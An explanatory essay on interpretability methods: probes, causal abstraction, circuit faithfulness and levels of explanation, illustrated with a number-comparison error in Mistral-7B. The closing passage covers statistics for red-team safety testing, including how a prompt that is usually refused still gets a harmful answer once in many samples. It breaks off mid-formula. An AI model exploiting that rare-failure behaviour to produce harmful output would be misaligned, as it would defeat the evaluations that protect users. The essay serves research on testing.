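# The right level for explaining a neural network's behaviour: the whole network, its representation space or its single units

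## Three levels at which a network can be explained

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, by adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. A language model (a network that produces text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) can have many billions of weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out why trained networks behave as they do. Its researchers disagree about the right level of explanation, meaning the size of the parts an explanation should refer to. Some treat the network as one object, some look for patterns across many internal values at once, and others study individual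 components.

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked nine language models questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Each question paired a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary notation. The right answer here is 580, since 5.7 × 10² is 570. If Mistral-7B, a small model with public weights, answers "580", why does it give that answer?

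One kind of explanation concerns the model as a whole. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, both small models, almost always name whichever number comes second, so their accuracy is 50% and 51% respectively, no better than chance. The answer 580 was therefore correct only because 580 came second, and the same habit gives a wrong answer when 580 comes first. This kind of explanation can also include training. When Yuchi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B further on such comparisons, its accuracy rose to 96%, so the habit plausibly reflects a lack of practice more than a fixed limit of the model.

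Another kind of explanation concerns what the network represented. Researchers can study this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property off a network's internal values. From the values that Mistral-7B computes on reading the question, a probe can pick out the larger number 96% of the time. Across the seven models with public weights, the probes reached 93% to 99%, while the models' own answers reached 50% to 70%. The information seems to be present but not reflected in the answers. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the models saw one worked example before answering and the probes worked on prompts without one. Yuchi and colleagues also did not change the internal values while a model was answering, so they showed that the information is present but not that the model uses it. They suspect that it appears too late in the network's processing to help.

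One can also ask which individual components were active when the model produced "580", and what each of them responds to in general. Yuchi and colleagues did not look for these. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, a study of a similar mistake, comes closer. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) examines why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranks 9.11 above 9.8, and lists internal elements with labels such as "magnitude comparator" and "decimal handler". (The elements come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites internal values as a sum of a few learned parts, so they are not the model's own components.)

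Researchers have also explained that mistake at other levels. The same study's central hypothesis is that the error depends on the format of the prompt, for instance on whether "Q:" precedes the question. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, instead attributes the error to how models split text into pieces. In its account, 9.11 becomes "9", "." and "11", 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", and the model compares the last pieces. These explanations may be compatible, but they constrain one another. If changing only the format removes the error while the numbers still split in the same way, the splitting cannot be the whole explanation.

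### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron is a small component that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is a single number, called the neuron's activation on those inputs.

Neurons are arranged in layers. A layer's activations on a given input, written as a list, form its activation vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The layer's representation space is the space of all the activation vectors it can produce. A direction in this space gives each neuron a weight, and a linear probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results to get one number. In Mistral-7B, one such probe recovers the logarithm of a number in the prompt with a median error of about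 2.3% in the number itself, at least on the artificial prompts used for the test. A single neuron is a direction with all its weight on one axis.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, the residual stream, to which successive layers add their results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard form. Leaving aside a rescaling step, if h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, then

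h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Attention, the first term added, moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately:

MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is the nonlinear function. W₁ maps the residual stream to a larger set of neurons, σ acts on each neuron separately, and W₂ maps the result back to the residual stream. In a language model, "neuron" usually means a member of this larger set.

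The MLP applies σ to each neuron separately, so the division into neurons affects what it computes. This makes a neuron at least a natural candidate for a meaningful part of the network, though whether it has a meaning that a person could state is an empirical question. An individual entry of the residual stream has no such special standing. As Barez and colleagues explain, one could rotate the stream's coordinate axes and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the network computes.

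### The behaviour and the parts that explain it

The behaviour to be explained is distinct from the parts used to explain it, but researchers can easily let their choice of parts decide both. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) criticises the tendency to start from a favoured object, such as the neuron, and then assume that the phenomenon is organised at whatever level the method gave promising results. The paper recommends specifying the behaviour first and treating the object as a hypothesis. Its examples support different levels of explanation. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task variables from the activity of a population of neurons after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for those variables. In artificial networks, Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that some single units had a recognisable meaning and that altering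 them changed the model's behaviour.

The number question could be about several behaviours. "Why did Mistral-7B answer 580 here?" is about one output. "Why is it right only half the time on such pairs?" is about a disposition. "Why does it fail on mixed notation when models compare two numbers in the same notation perfectly?" is about a contrast. The habit of picking the second number answers the first two questions rather well, but not the third.

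Researchers already distinguish explanations of one answer from explanations of a general disposition. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) call an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it concerns the network's overall decision logic, with semi-local cases in between. In research on circuits (small sets of connected components that supposedly produce a behaviour), Barez and colleagues similarly separate work that traces one output from work that looks for the components behind a capability, which researchers define by a dataset of questions.

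An explanation's scope, local or global, can vary independently of its level. "It chose 580 because 580 came second" is a local explanation at the whole-network level, because it treats the network as one object and explains one answer. "This neuron responds to decimal points" is global, even though it concerns a single neuron, because it covers every input the network might receive. Evidence for a claim of one scope does not automatically support a claim of the other.

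### The taxonomy of 2018

The division into levels goes back, in something close to its present form, to Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*. Their starting point was the sheer number of operations in a network. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs some 10 billion operations to classify one picture, yet all of this passes through only about 100 layers. They proposed studying the information at these bottlenecks at three grains:

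- by layer, taking all the information in a layer together, for instance by testing whether a layer of a network trained on everyday objects also helps to tell bird species apart;
- by unit, taking single neurons or filters, for instance by measuring how well one of them locates a texture or an object in a picture;
- by vector, taking other directions in representation space, for instance a direction that lines up with a concept that people recognise.

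The unit grain corresponds to the single-unit level here. Layers and vectors both belong to the representation-space level, since a vector is a direction in the space that a layer's activations span. The whole network is missing because the list covers only explanations of representation, which describe what information a network contains. Gilpin and colleagues had a separate branch for explanations of processing, which account for why a given input leads to a given output. That branch includes much of what now counts as whole-network explanation. One method, LIME, varies an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that imitates the network near that input. Other methods extract rules from the network's inputs and outputs alone.

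The match is imperfect because the processing branch also includes methods that explain single units by deriving a rule for each neuron. Zhang and colleagues objected to the branch on different grounds, because it groups LIME and rule extraction together as ways of building a stand-in for the network, although LIME explains one prediction and extracted rules usually cover all predictions.

Listing the possible levels doesn't show which one is right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the problem as finding a network's natural divisions, and casts doubt on the obvious candidates. Single neurons often respond to several kinds of thing, and experiments that edit whole layers suggest that layers are too coarse.

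### "Feature" and "unit"

The literature uses "unit" and "feature" loosely enough to cause confusion. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a unit as any function of the input that yields a single number, which includes neurons, directions and the elements of a sparse autoencoder. This definition lets them score verbal descriptions of all of these by one method, but it would erase the difference between the level of the representation space and that of single units. The meaning of "feature" varies even more. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it purely geometrically, as any subspace of a representation, and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to predict the presence of a concept and influence behaviour connected with that concept. A direction found by a probe is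 therefore a feature by the geometric definition but may not be one by the stricter definition.

Here, a unit, or neuron, is one numbered component of a layer that outputs a single number. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents. Researchers assume that the network often represents a feature along a direction. Learned features are the elements that a sparse autoencoder finds, and researchers do not yet know how many of them are features of the network.

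### Two neurons and two features

A very small network makes the difference between the levels exact. It represents two features, a and b, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, in two neurons with activations

h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2

and its output is

y = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = a.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a alone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
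| b alone | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| both | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |

An observer who sees only the inputs and outputs can correctly conclude that the output follows a and ignores b, which is enough for many purposes. But the observer cannot tell whether the network represents b internally, because a network that had one neuron carrying a, and did not represent b at all, would produce the same outputs.

Neuron 1 has an activation of 0.71 when either a or b is present alone. Anyone who collected the inputs that activate it would find two unrelated kinds and call it polysemantic. Neuron 2 is no clearer on its own, since its activation is 0 both when the features are absent and when both are present. The two activations and the output weights together determine everything the network does, so the ambiguity comes from interpreting the neurons one at a time.

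The direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which exactly equals a, and the direction (1, −1)/√2 gives exactly b. A probe for b would therefore always be right, even though b has no effect on the output. The number probes in Mistral-7B leave this possibility open. An intervention, a change to internal values while the network runs, separates the two features. Adding 1 along the direction for a raises the output by 1, while adding any amount along the direction for b leaves the output unchanged, because the two neurons change by opposite amounts, which cancel.

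Intervening on a single neuron gives a more confusing result. Setting neuron 1 to zero changes the output to (a − b)/2. When only a is present, the output falls from 1 to 0.5, so neuron 1 clearly matters. But when only b is present, the output becomes −0.5, and a researcher might wrongly take this as evidence that the intact network's behaviour depends on b.

The feature directions in this example lie at an angle to the neuron axes, but this is not superposition, where a network stores more features than a layer has neurons. Since the example has no nonlinear function, a network with h₁ = a, h₂ = b and y = h₁ would behave identically. The same is true in the residual stream. If each neuron passes through ReLU, as in an MLP, the two networks behave differently. When b alone is present, neuron 2 outputs 0 instead of −0.71, so the original network outputs 0.5, while the rearranged one still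 outputs 0.

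## What makes one level of explanation better than another

The two-neuron network is small enough that a complete account of its arithmetic is short. The language model Mistral-7B has about seven billion weights, so a full record of how it arrived at "580" would list billions of multiplications and additions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call such a record the "straightforward explanation" of an output. One exists for every network and input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output. They accept it as a valid explanation because it refers to real parts of the network, traces an unbroken causal chain and could be shown wrong. But it compresses nothing and treats every input separately. Someone who had read the whole record for "580" would have to work through a second record to learn what the model answers when the two numbers are swapped.

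A good explanation therefore has to do more than describe the computation accurately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assemble 14 criteria from the philosophy of science. The criteria most relevant to choosing a level concern truth, brevity, stability (across inputs and across retrained copies of a network) and usefulness for prediction or intervention.

### Truth and brevity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. If a network adds three numbers, "it adds the first two, then the third" and "it adds the last two, then the first" are both behaviourally faithful, because they give the same total. Only internal evidence could show which order the network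 follows, if either.

Brevity is hard to measure because different measures can rank explanations differently. One can count the things an explanation mentions or the bits needed to write it down, or measure the length of the shortest program that generates it. A single neuron and a direction in a layer of 4,096 neurons each count as one thing, but writing down the direction takes 4,096 numbers, while the neuron needs only its index. The choice of measure can therefore favour one level before anyone examines the network.

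Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine truth and brevity in a criterion they take from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation is hard to vary. They define

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. E is hard to vary if no small edit raises hv(E). For example, suppose the account of Mistral-7B is that it names the second number with probability 0.95, and that it does name the second number in all of 100 trials. Then log₂ Acc(E) is 100 × log₂ 0.95, or about −7.4 bits. The logarithm cannot rise above zero, so an amendment such as "except when the first number starts with 9" cannot pay for itself if it takes more than 7.4 bits to state.

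### Stability and usefulness

Anyone who exchanges two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gets a network that computes exactly the same function. An explanation that mentions "neuron 17" is now wrong, and one in terms of directions needs its coordinates relabelled, while an account of the network's overall behaviour stands as it was. Training again from a new random start can change far more than the numbering. In work that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites, the algorithms that circuits carry out stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes even when the components carrying them out changed. (Learned features have a stability problem of their own.)

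This favours larger or more abstract descriptions, but there are exceptions. Mistral-7B's habit of naming the second number is a whole-network explanation, but the habit largely disappeared after Yuchi and colleagues trained the model further.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, illustrate usefulness with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability testing would not have foreseen this, and that highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture does not explain why CLIP relied on it. In 2021 Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and predicts similar ones with other labels.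 Someone might also have guessed this from the training task, since writing in a picture is a good clue to its caption. The case therefore shows that studying single neurons can yield a useful prediction, but not that it was the only way to reach it.

### Marr's three levels

"Level" has an older meaning in cognitive science, which is easy to confuse with the size of the parts. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that fully understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why it solves that one. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level covers what physically carries out the procedure. Marr's example was a cash register. Its problem is to find a total that doesn't depend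 on the order in which items go through the till, which is why addition is the right operation. The algorithm might add decimal digits and carry, and the implementation might be cogs or transistors.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. It starts with the problem the model is trained to solve, predicting the next token of a text, because people specified that part. McCoy and colleagues had reasoned in 2024 that a system trained this way should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. When they asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. On messages in a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51%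 when the decoded text was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. This pattern could be predicted without looking inside GPT-4, but the prediction does not identify which internal process goes wrong.

Ku and colleagues recommend studying the algorithmic level with the methods of cognitive psychology, such as analysing error patterns and asking a model how similar two things are. They assign work on neurons, circuits, sparse autoencoders and the geometry of populations of neurons to the implementation level.

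Their scheme therefore puts parts of very different sizes at a single one of Marr's levels, and under it researchers infer algorithms from the behaviour of the whole network. But researchers can ask all of Marr's questions about a part of any size. The table shows this for a model that compares numbers, though the row on the single neuron is invented.

| Part | Problem | Algorithm | Implementation |
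|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Answer which number is larger | Name the second one | All the weights |
| Direction | Make a number's size available | Approximate its logarithm by a weighted sum | Weights that write to and read from the direction |
| Single neuron | Signal a decimal point | Compare a weighted sum with a threshold | The neuron's own weights |

Researchers also disagree about where Marr's boundaries fall in a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve "implementation" for the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them, and count explanations of internal mechanisms as algorithmic. By this definition, people already know nearly everything about the implementation. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, agree that the substrate, the architecture and the training objective are well understood, but note that many of the models' abilities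 were still a surprise. An argument for starting with Marr's top question therefore does not by itself justify treating the network as one object.

### A microprocessor, one transistor at a time

Experiments on a system's parts may not be informative even when the parts are perfectly understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its registers and arithmetic units to its adders, logic gates and 3,510 transistors. The researchers treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

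Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" for a neuroscientist to conclude that some of these are Donkey Kong transistors. The transistors belong to simple devices such as adders, and a game fails without one only because it needs that device's operation.

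Recording activity also misled Jonas and Kording. Some transistors switched at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, yet none of the five they present is directly related to brightness. Looking at larger patterns was only somewhat more informative. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some of these tracked the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them reveals little about how the chip processes information. The small size of the parts was therefore only part of the problem. Starting a game involves many operations at once, and they suggest that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

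A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, disputes the analogy between neural networks and computer chips. Chip designers develop each layer of a computer separately and hide its workings from the layers above, so there is little reason for a transistor to correlate with anything in a game the computer runs. Training adjusts all of a neural network's weights together, according to how well the whole network performs. The blogger guesses that this makes its internal parts correlate more closely with the things the network deals with, and points out that researchers find many more interpretable units in networks than in chips.

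This guess about how often a unit will have a recognisable meaning is plausible, and CLIP's neurons fit it. But it doesn't make the effect of removing a unit easier to interpret, and in one respect that effect is harder to interpret in a trained network than in a chip. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured effect therefore combines what the head did with how the rest of the network responds to losing it.

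### Swapping values to test a high-level account

Causal abstraction tests whether a simple, high-level account of a network's internal workings is true. Geiger, Lu and colleagues introduce it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) with a network that takes three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network computes the sum as (x + y) + z.

The first step is to write the hypothesis as a causal model, that is, a set of variables and rules for computing one from another. Here an intermediate variable S holds x + y, and the output is S + z. The second step is to propose a location L in the network, some set of neurons, that plays the part of S. The third is an interchange intervention:

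1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6 and record the activations at L. If the hypothesis is right, they encode 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the activations at L with the recorded ones.

The causal model predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. If the network outputs 6, L made no difference to the sum. If it outputs 9, L may have held x alone, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

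An output of 12 is encouraging, but these particular inputs cannot settle the matter. If L had held y + z, the result would have been 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. Recording from 4, 7, 9 instead separates the hypotheses, because x + y now predicts 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 and y + z predicts 1 + 7 + 9 = 17. For this reason Geiger and colleagues require a match for every pair of inputs. If a is the input being run and a′ the one supplying the replacement, then

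C with S set from a′, run on a = N with L set from a′, run on a

for all a and a′, where C is the causal model and N the network. With three digits there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million pairs, few enough to check. A similar test for z completes the proof that C is an abstraction of N. Unlike a probe, the test also shows that the network uses what L holds.

Nobody can check every pair for a language model, so researchers report the share of swaps that come out as predicted. Partial success is common. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, adds three numbers. It treats each layer as being in one of five possible states: all three numbers still separate, one of the three possible pairs already added, or everything added.

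Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another when both are full of words like "every", "some" and "no". A classifier built on the language model BERT got 88% right, and an older kind of network got 46%. Swapping activations showed that the BERT model had partly adopted the tree-shaped logic the researchers had used to generate the examples, while the weaker network showed no sign of it. This explains, without referring to any individual neuron, why one network succeeds. The causal model can also be much simpler than the network, because it can leave out connections that make no difference at its own level.

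### Scoring a circuit

Research on circuits tests whether an explanation is true by measuring how much of a behaviour a few components can sustain. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They attributed the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes, which they judged by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality (whether it contains anything superfluous).

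*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives definitions of the first two. Let m be a measure of performance, M the full model, C the circuit, C̄ everything outside the circuit, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Ablation here means fixing a component at its average activation. Averaging over inputs,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

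A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" to "John" by a margin of 5. The margin is 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 when only the circuit is left running, and 1.4 when only the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

Suppose that two separate groups of neurons can each produce the full margin of 5 alone. Each group then has a faithfulness of 1, but also the worst possible completeness, 1, because when one is removed, the other still produces the full margin. Something like this happens in practice. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. Their faithfulness averaged 1.01 (it can exceed 1 if the neurons left out suppressed the answer on balance).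 Ablating the circuit typically cut the probability of the right word to 12% of its original value, while ablating 11 random neurons hardly changed it. For some prompts, though, a small circuit reproduced the prediction and removing it left much of the probability intact, which indicates redundant pathways.

The scores also depend on how one measures them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, seemingly reasonable changes to the ablation method often alter faithfulness significantly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that circuits which do well under mean ablation are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Smaller circuits also tend to be less faithful, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding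 methods, measures faithfulness at many sizes. It scores a circuit's performance separately from how closely it matches the model, because a circuit that outperforms the model does not represent it faithfully.

Explanations can be unstable across inputs even when the wording changes only slightly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2 for the Mary-and-John task. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. By the formula above, a negative score means that running the circuit alone is worse than ablating everything. A circuit found on another variant of the task did better on the two-person sentences, scoring 0.42. Any claim about "the circuit" for a task therefore has to specify the inputs and the method.

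### Several explanations for one network

In 2025 Méloux and colleagues pointed out a more basic difficulty, which is that several circuits or algorithms may fit the same network. Redundant pathways are one cause. Another arises in causal abstraction, where swapping activations can fail to distinguish between algorithms. For example, a layer may store x, y and z in three neurons, which the next layer adds in one step. Replacing the first two neurons' activations with those from another input gives x′ + y′ + z, as "(x + y) + z" predicts. Replacing the last two gives x + y′ + z′, as "x + (y + z)" predicts. Both algorithms pass every swap, yet the network adds neither pair first.

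Chughtai and colleagues in 2023, and Stander and colleagues in 2024, analysed the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that the proposed mechanisms are inconsistent with each other.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) replies that researchers should give up the assumption of a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and molecules without asking which is the real level, and a part at one level has its own mechanism at the next level down. The best description of a network would likewise depend on whether one wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. This view works well for the three-neuron layer, since both accounts are true as coarse descriptions and are wrong only if read as a sequence in time.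 It does not help researchers choose between two proposed mechanisms that cannot both be true.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say how much their evidence establishes. Explanations that available experiments cannot distinguish form an equivalence class, and a study should claim only what all members of the class share. New experiments can split the class. In the three-neuron layer, replacing only the first neuron would do this. If the replacement changes x but not y, the layer has not yet merged the two.

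Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structure, and that criteria such as simplicity and success on new data are guides to it. They prefer the compact proof, a method in which researchers use an explanation to prove how well the model performs, and a better explanation allows a shorter proof. If they are right, more evidence should eventually resolve the conflict over the algorithmic task. Williams and colleagues would expect more than one account to remain, at least where the accounts serve different purposes.

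### How free the translation may be

The other uniqueness problem concerns the alignment map, the translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that almost any algorithm fits almost any network if the map can be any function.

Suppose, for example, that location L in the adding network holds x + y as a single number. Someone claims that the network stores half of x + y, rounded down, together with the remainder, and later computes twice the half plus the remainder plus z. For the inputs 1, 2, 3, the half is 1 and the remainder is 1. If we replace that remainder with the 0 from an input where x + y is even, the claim predicts an output of 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. To run the test, the map converts the 3 at L into "half 1, remainder 1", changes the remainder to 0, and writes back a 2. The network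 then outputs 2 + 3 = 5, so the claim passes even though the map did the dividing and the network never did.

One remedy is to restrict the map. Geiger and colleagues matched each variable to a set of neurons, and many later researchers have allowed only linear maps, which amounts to looking for variables along directions. Either rule excludes the halving story, but each also assumes something about how networks encode information, so the test cannot justify the choice between neurons and directions. Checking the map on fresh inputs would not expose the halving story, because it works for every input. It works better to count the map as part of the explanation and prefer simpler explanations. Halving and reassembling a number adds length without improving accuracy, so the plain sum is the better explanation. There is no settled way to weigh a map's complexity against the accuracy it adds,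 and a different weighting could change which level looks best.

### The level as a hypothesis

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu and colleagues propose that evidence should decide the level too. The first of their six principles, numbered zero, is that every finding depends partly on how researchers measured it. The next is that the explanatory object is a hypothesis, which evidence from adjacent levels can test. The prefrontal cortex study did this by testing selective neurons against the rest of their population. Researchers who have found a pattern across a population can also test whether a few neurons or a local circuit would be enough to explain the behaviour.

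The remaining principles distinguish between claims that are easy to confuse. A network may represent something without using it, a component may matter without performing the particular operation attributed to it, and several components may have roles without being organised in the way proposed. The last principle is to look for what stays constant across conditions or retrained copies of the network, and then to reconsider the original choice of level.

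An experiment on mice shows how a wider intervention can correct the conclusion drawn from a narrow one. Neurons on both sides of a region of the motor cortex are active during the delay in which a mouse prepares a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side could sustain the preparation and restore the other. Studying one side alone would not have revealed this, and could have suggested that the interruption hardly mattered. Redundant circuits in a language model also need to be tested together.

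Hu and colleagues support their principles with past studies but have not tested whether researchers who follow them reach better explanations. They also give no rule for weighing conflicting evidence from adjacent levels, though they allow that several levels may each capture part of a mechanism. Their procedure would still have caught the error about the Donkey Kong transistors. The level above a transistor is the adder it belongs to. If the adder explains why the game fails, other programs that need the same addition should also fail, whatever the game, and programs that never use the adder should run.

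## Explaining the network as a whole

Explanations of the network as a whole take two forms. One describes the network's dispositions, or what it tends to do under given conditions. Researchers establish these by testing the network and changing its inputs in controlled ways. For example, swapping the two numbers in a question shows that Mistral-7B tends to name whichever comes second. The other form explains the network by its origin, meaning its training objective, its training data and the learning rule that adjusted its weights. The prediction that GPT-4 would count better when the answer was a common number is of this kind because it was based on the task of predicting text.

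Neither form mentions anything inside the finished network, so neither depends on whether neurons or directions are the right parts.

### Explaining a network by its training

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a network is far easier to understand through the code that trains it than through the resulting weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and programmers understand those lines well enough to teach them and write useful variants. The trained network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect all of them, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they understand how the network recognises a cat in a picture.

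Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by how far each thing can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules is unbeatable. Nobody knows a comparably short way to evaluate a position in Go. Books of advice help, but however many rules a player learns, there is still a lot of information in the remaining ones about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising everyday things is similarly hard to compress because so much of it depends on particular facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which nobody could work out from a general principle. A network that performs well has to store many such facts, so a short description of it would omit most of them. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled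 photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed networks.

This is a good argument against expecting a short description of everything a network does, but a much weaker one against short descriptions of single behaviours. Mistral-7B's habit can be stated in one sentence, and a small circuit accounts fairly well for how GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentences. Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that a simplified model of a computation could be useful for prediction, and that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

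Training code also explains less than its clarity suggests. It is short because it leaves out the data, and the same code run on different data produces a different network. For example, nobody could tell from Mistral-7B's training code that the model would favour the second number.

Training-data attribution tries to link a behaviour to particular training examples. Barez and colleagues describe several methods. One searches the training text for passages that match an output word for word. Another estimates how the weights, and therefore the output, would change if a given example had counted for more in training. A third retrains the network on different subsets of the data. All of them trace the behaviour to the data without examining the computation in between. Researchers increasingly combine them with studies of the network's internals, which can suggest an origin for a behaviour that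 researchers then check by searching the data.

Changing the training and observing the behaviour gives more direct evidence. Yuchi and colleagues largely removed Mistral-7B's tendency to favour the second number by training the model further, but their experiment does not show which of the original training texts, if any, caused that tendency.

### What tests can establish

One success can be enough to show that a model has a capability. If a model writes a working program for a task that nobody had set before, no theory of its internals could show that it can't write one. But the success has to be unlikely to happen by luck. Mistral-7B's answer of 580, for example, was lucky and so provided no evidence of a capability. The model should also not have seen the answer in training. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's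 score.

Repeated tests can also limit how often a model fails. Suppose it fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been above 95%. A rate of 0.1% still means 10,000 failures in ten million uses. Weaker claims need far fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing systems that learn by trial and error, uses the same formula to show that a limit of 5% with 90% confidence requires about 45 trials without a failure.

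*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of harmful prompts commonly used in safety tests. A model that produced harmful output 0.1% of the time would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts in one set, StrongREJECT. Lowering that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets has only 2,100.

A tester can learn more from each prompt by finding out how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt which usually gets a refusal may still get a harmful answer once in a thousand samples. They call the chance of this, p, the prompt's elicitation probability. They convert it to a score,

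ψ = −log(−log p)

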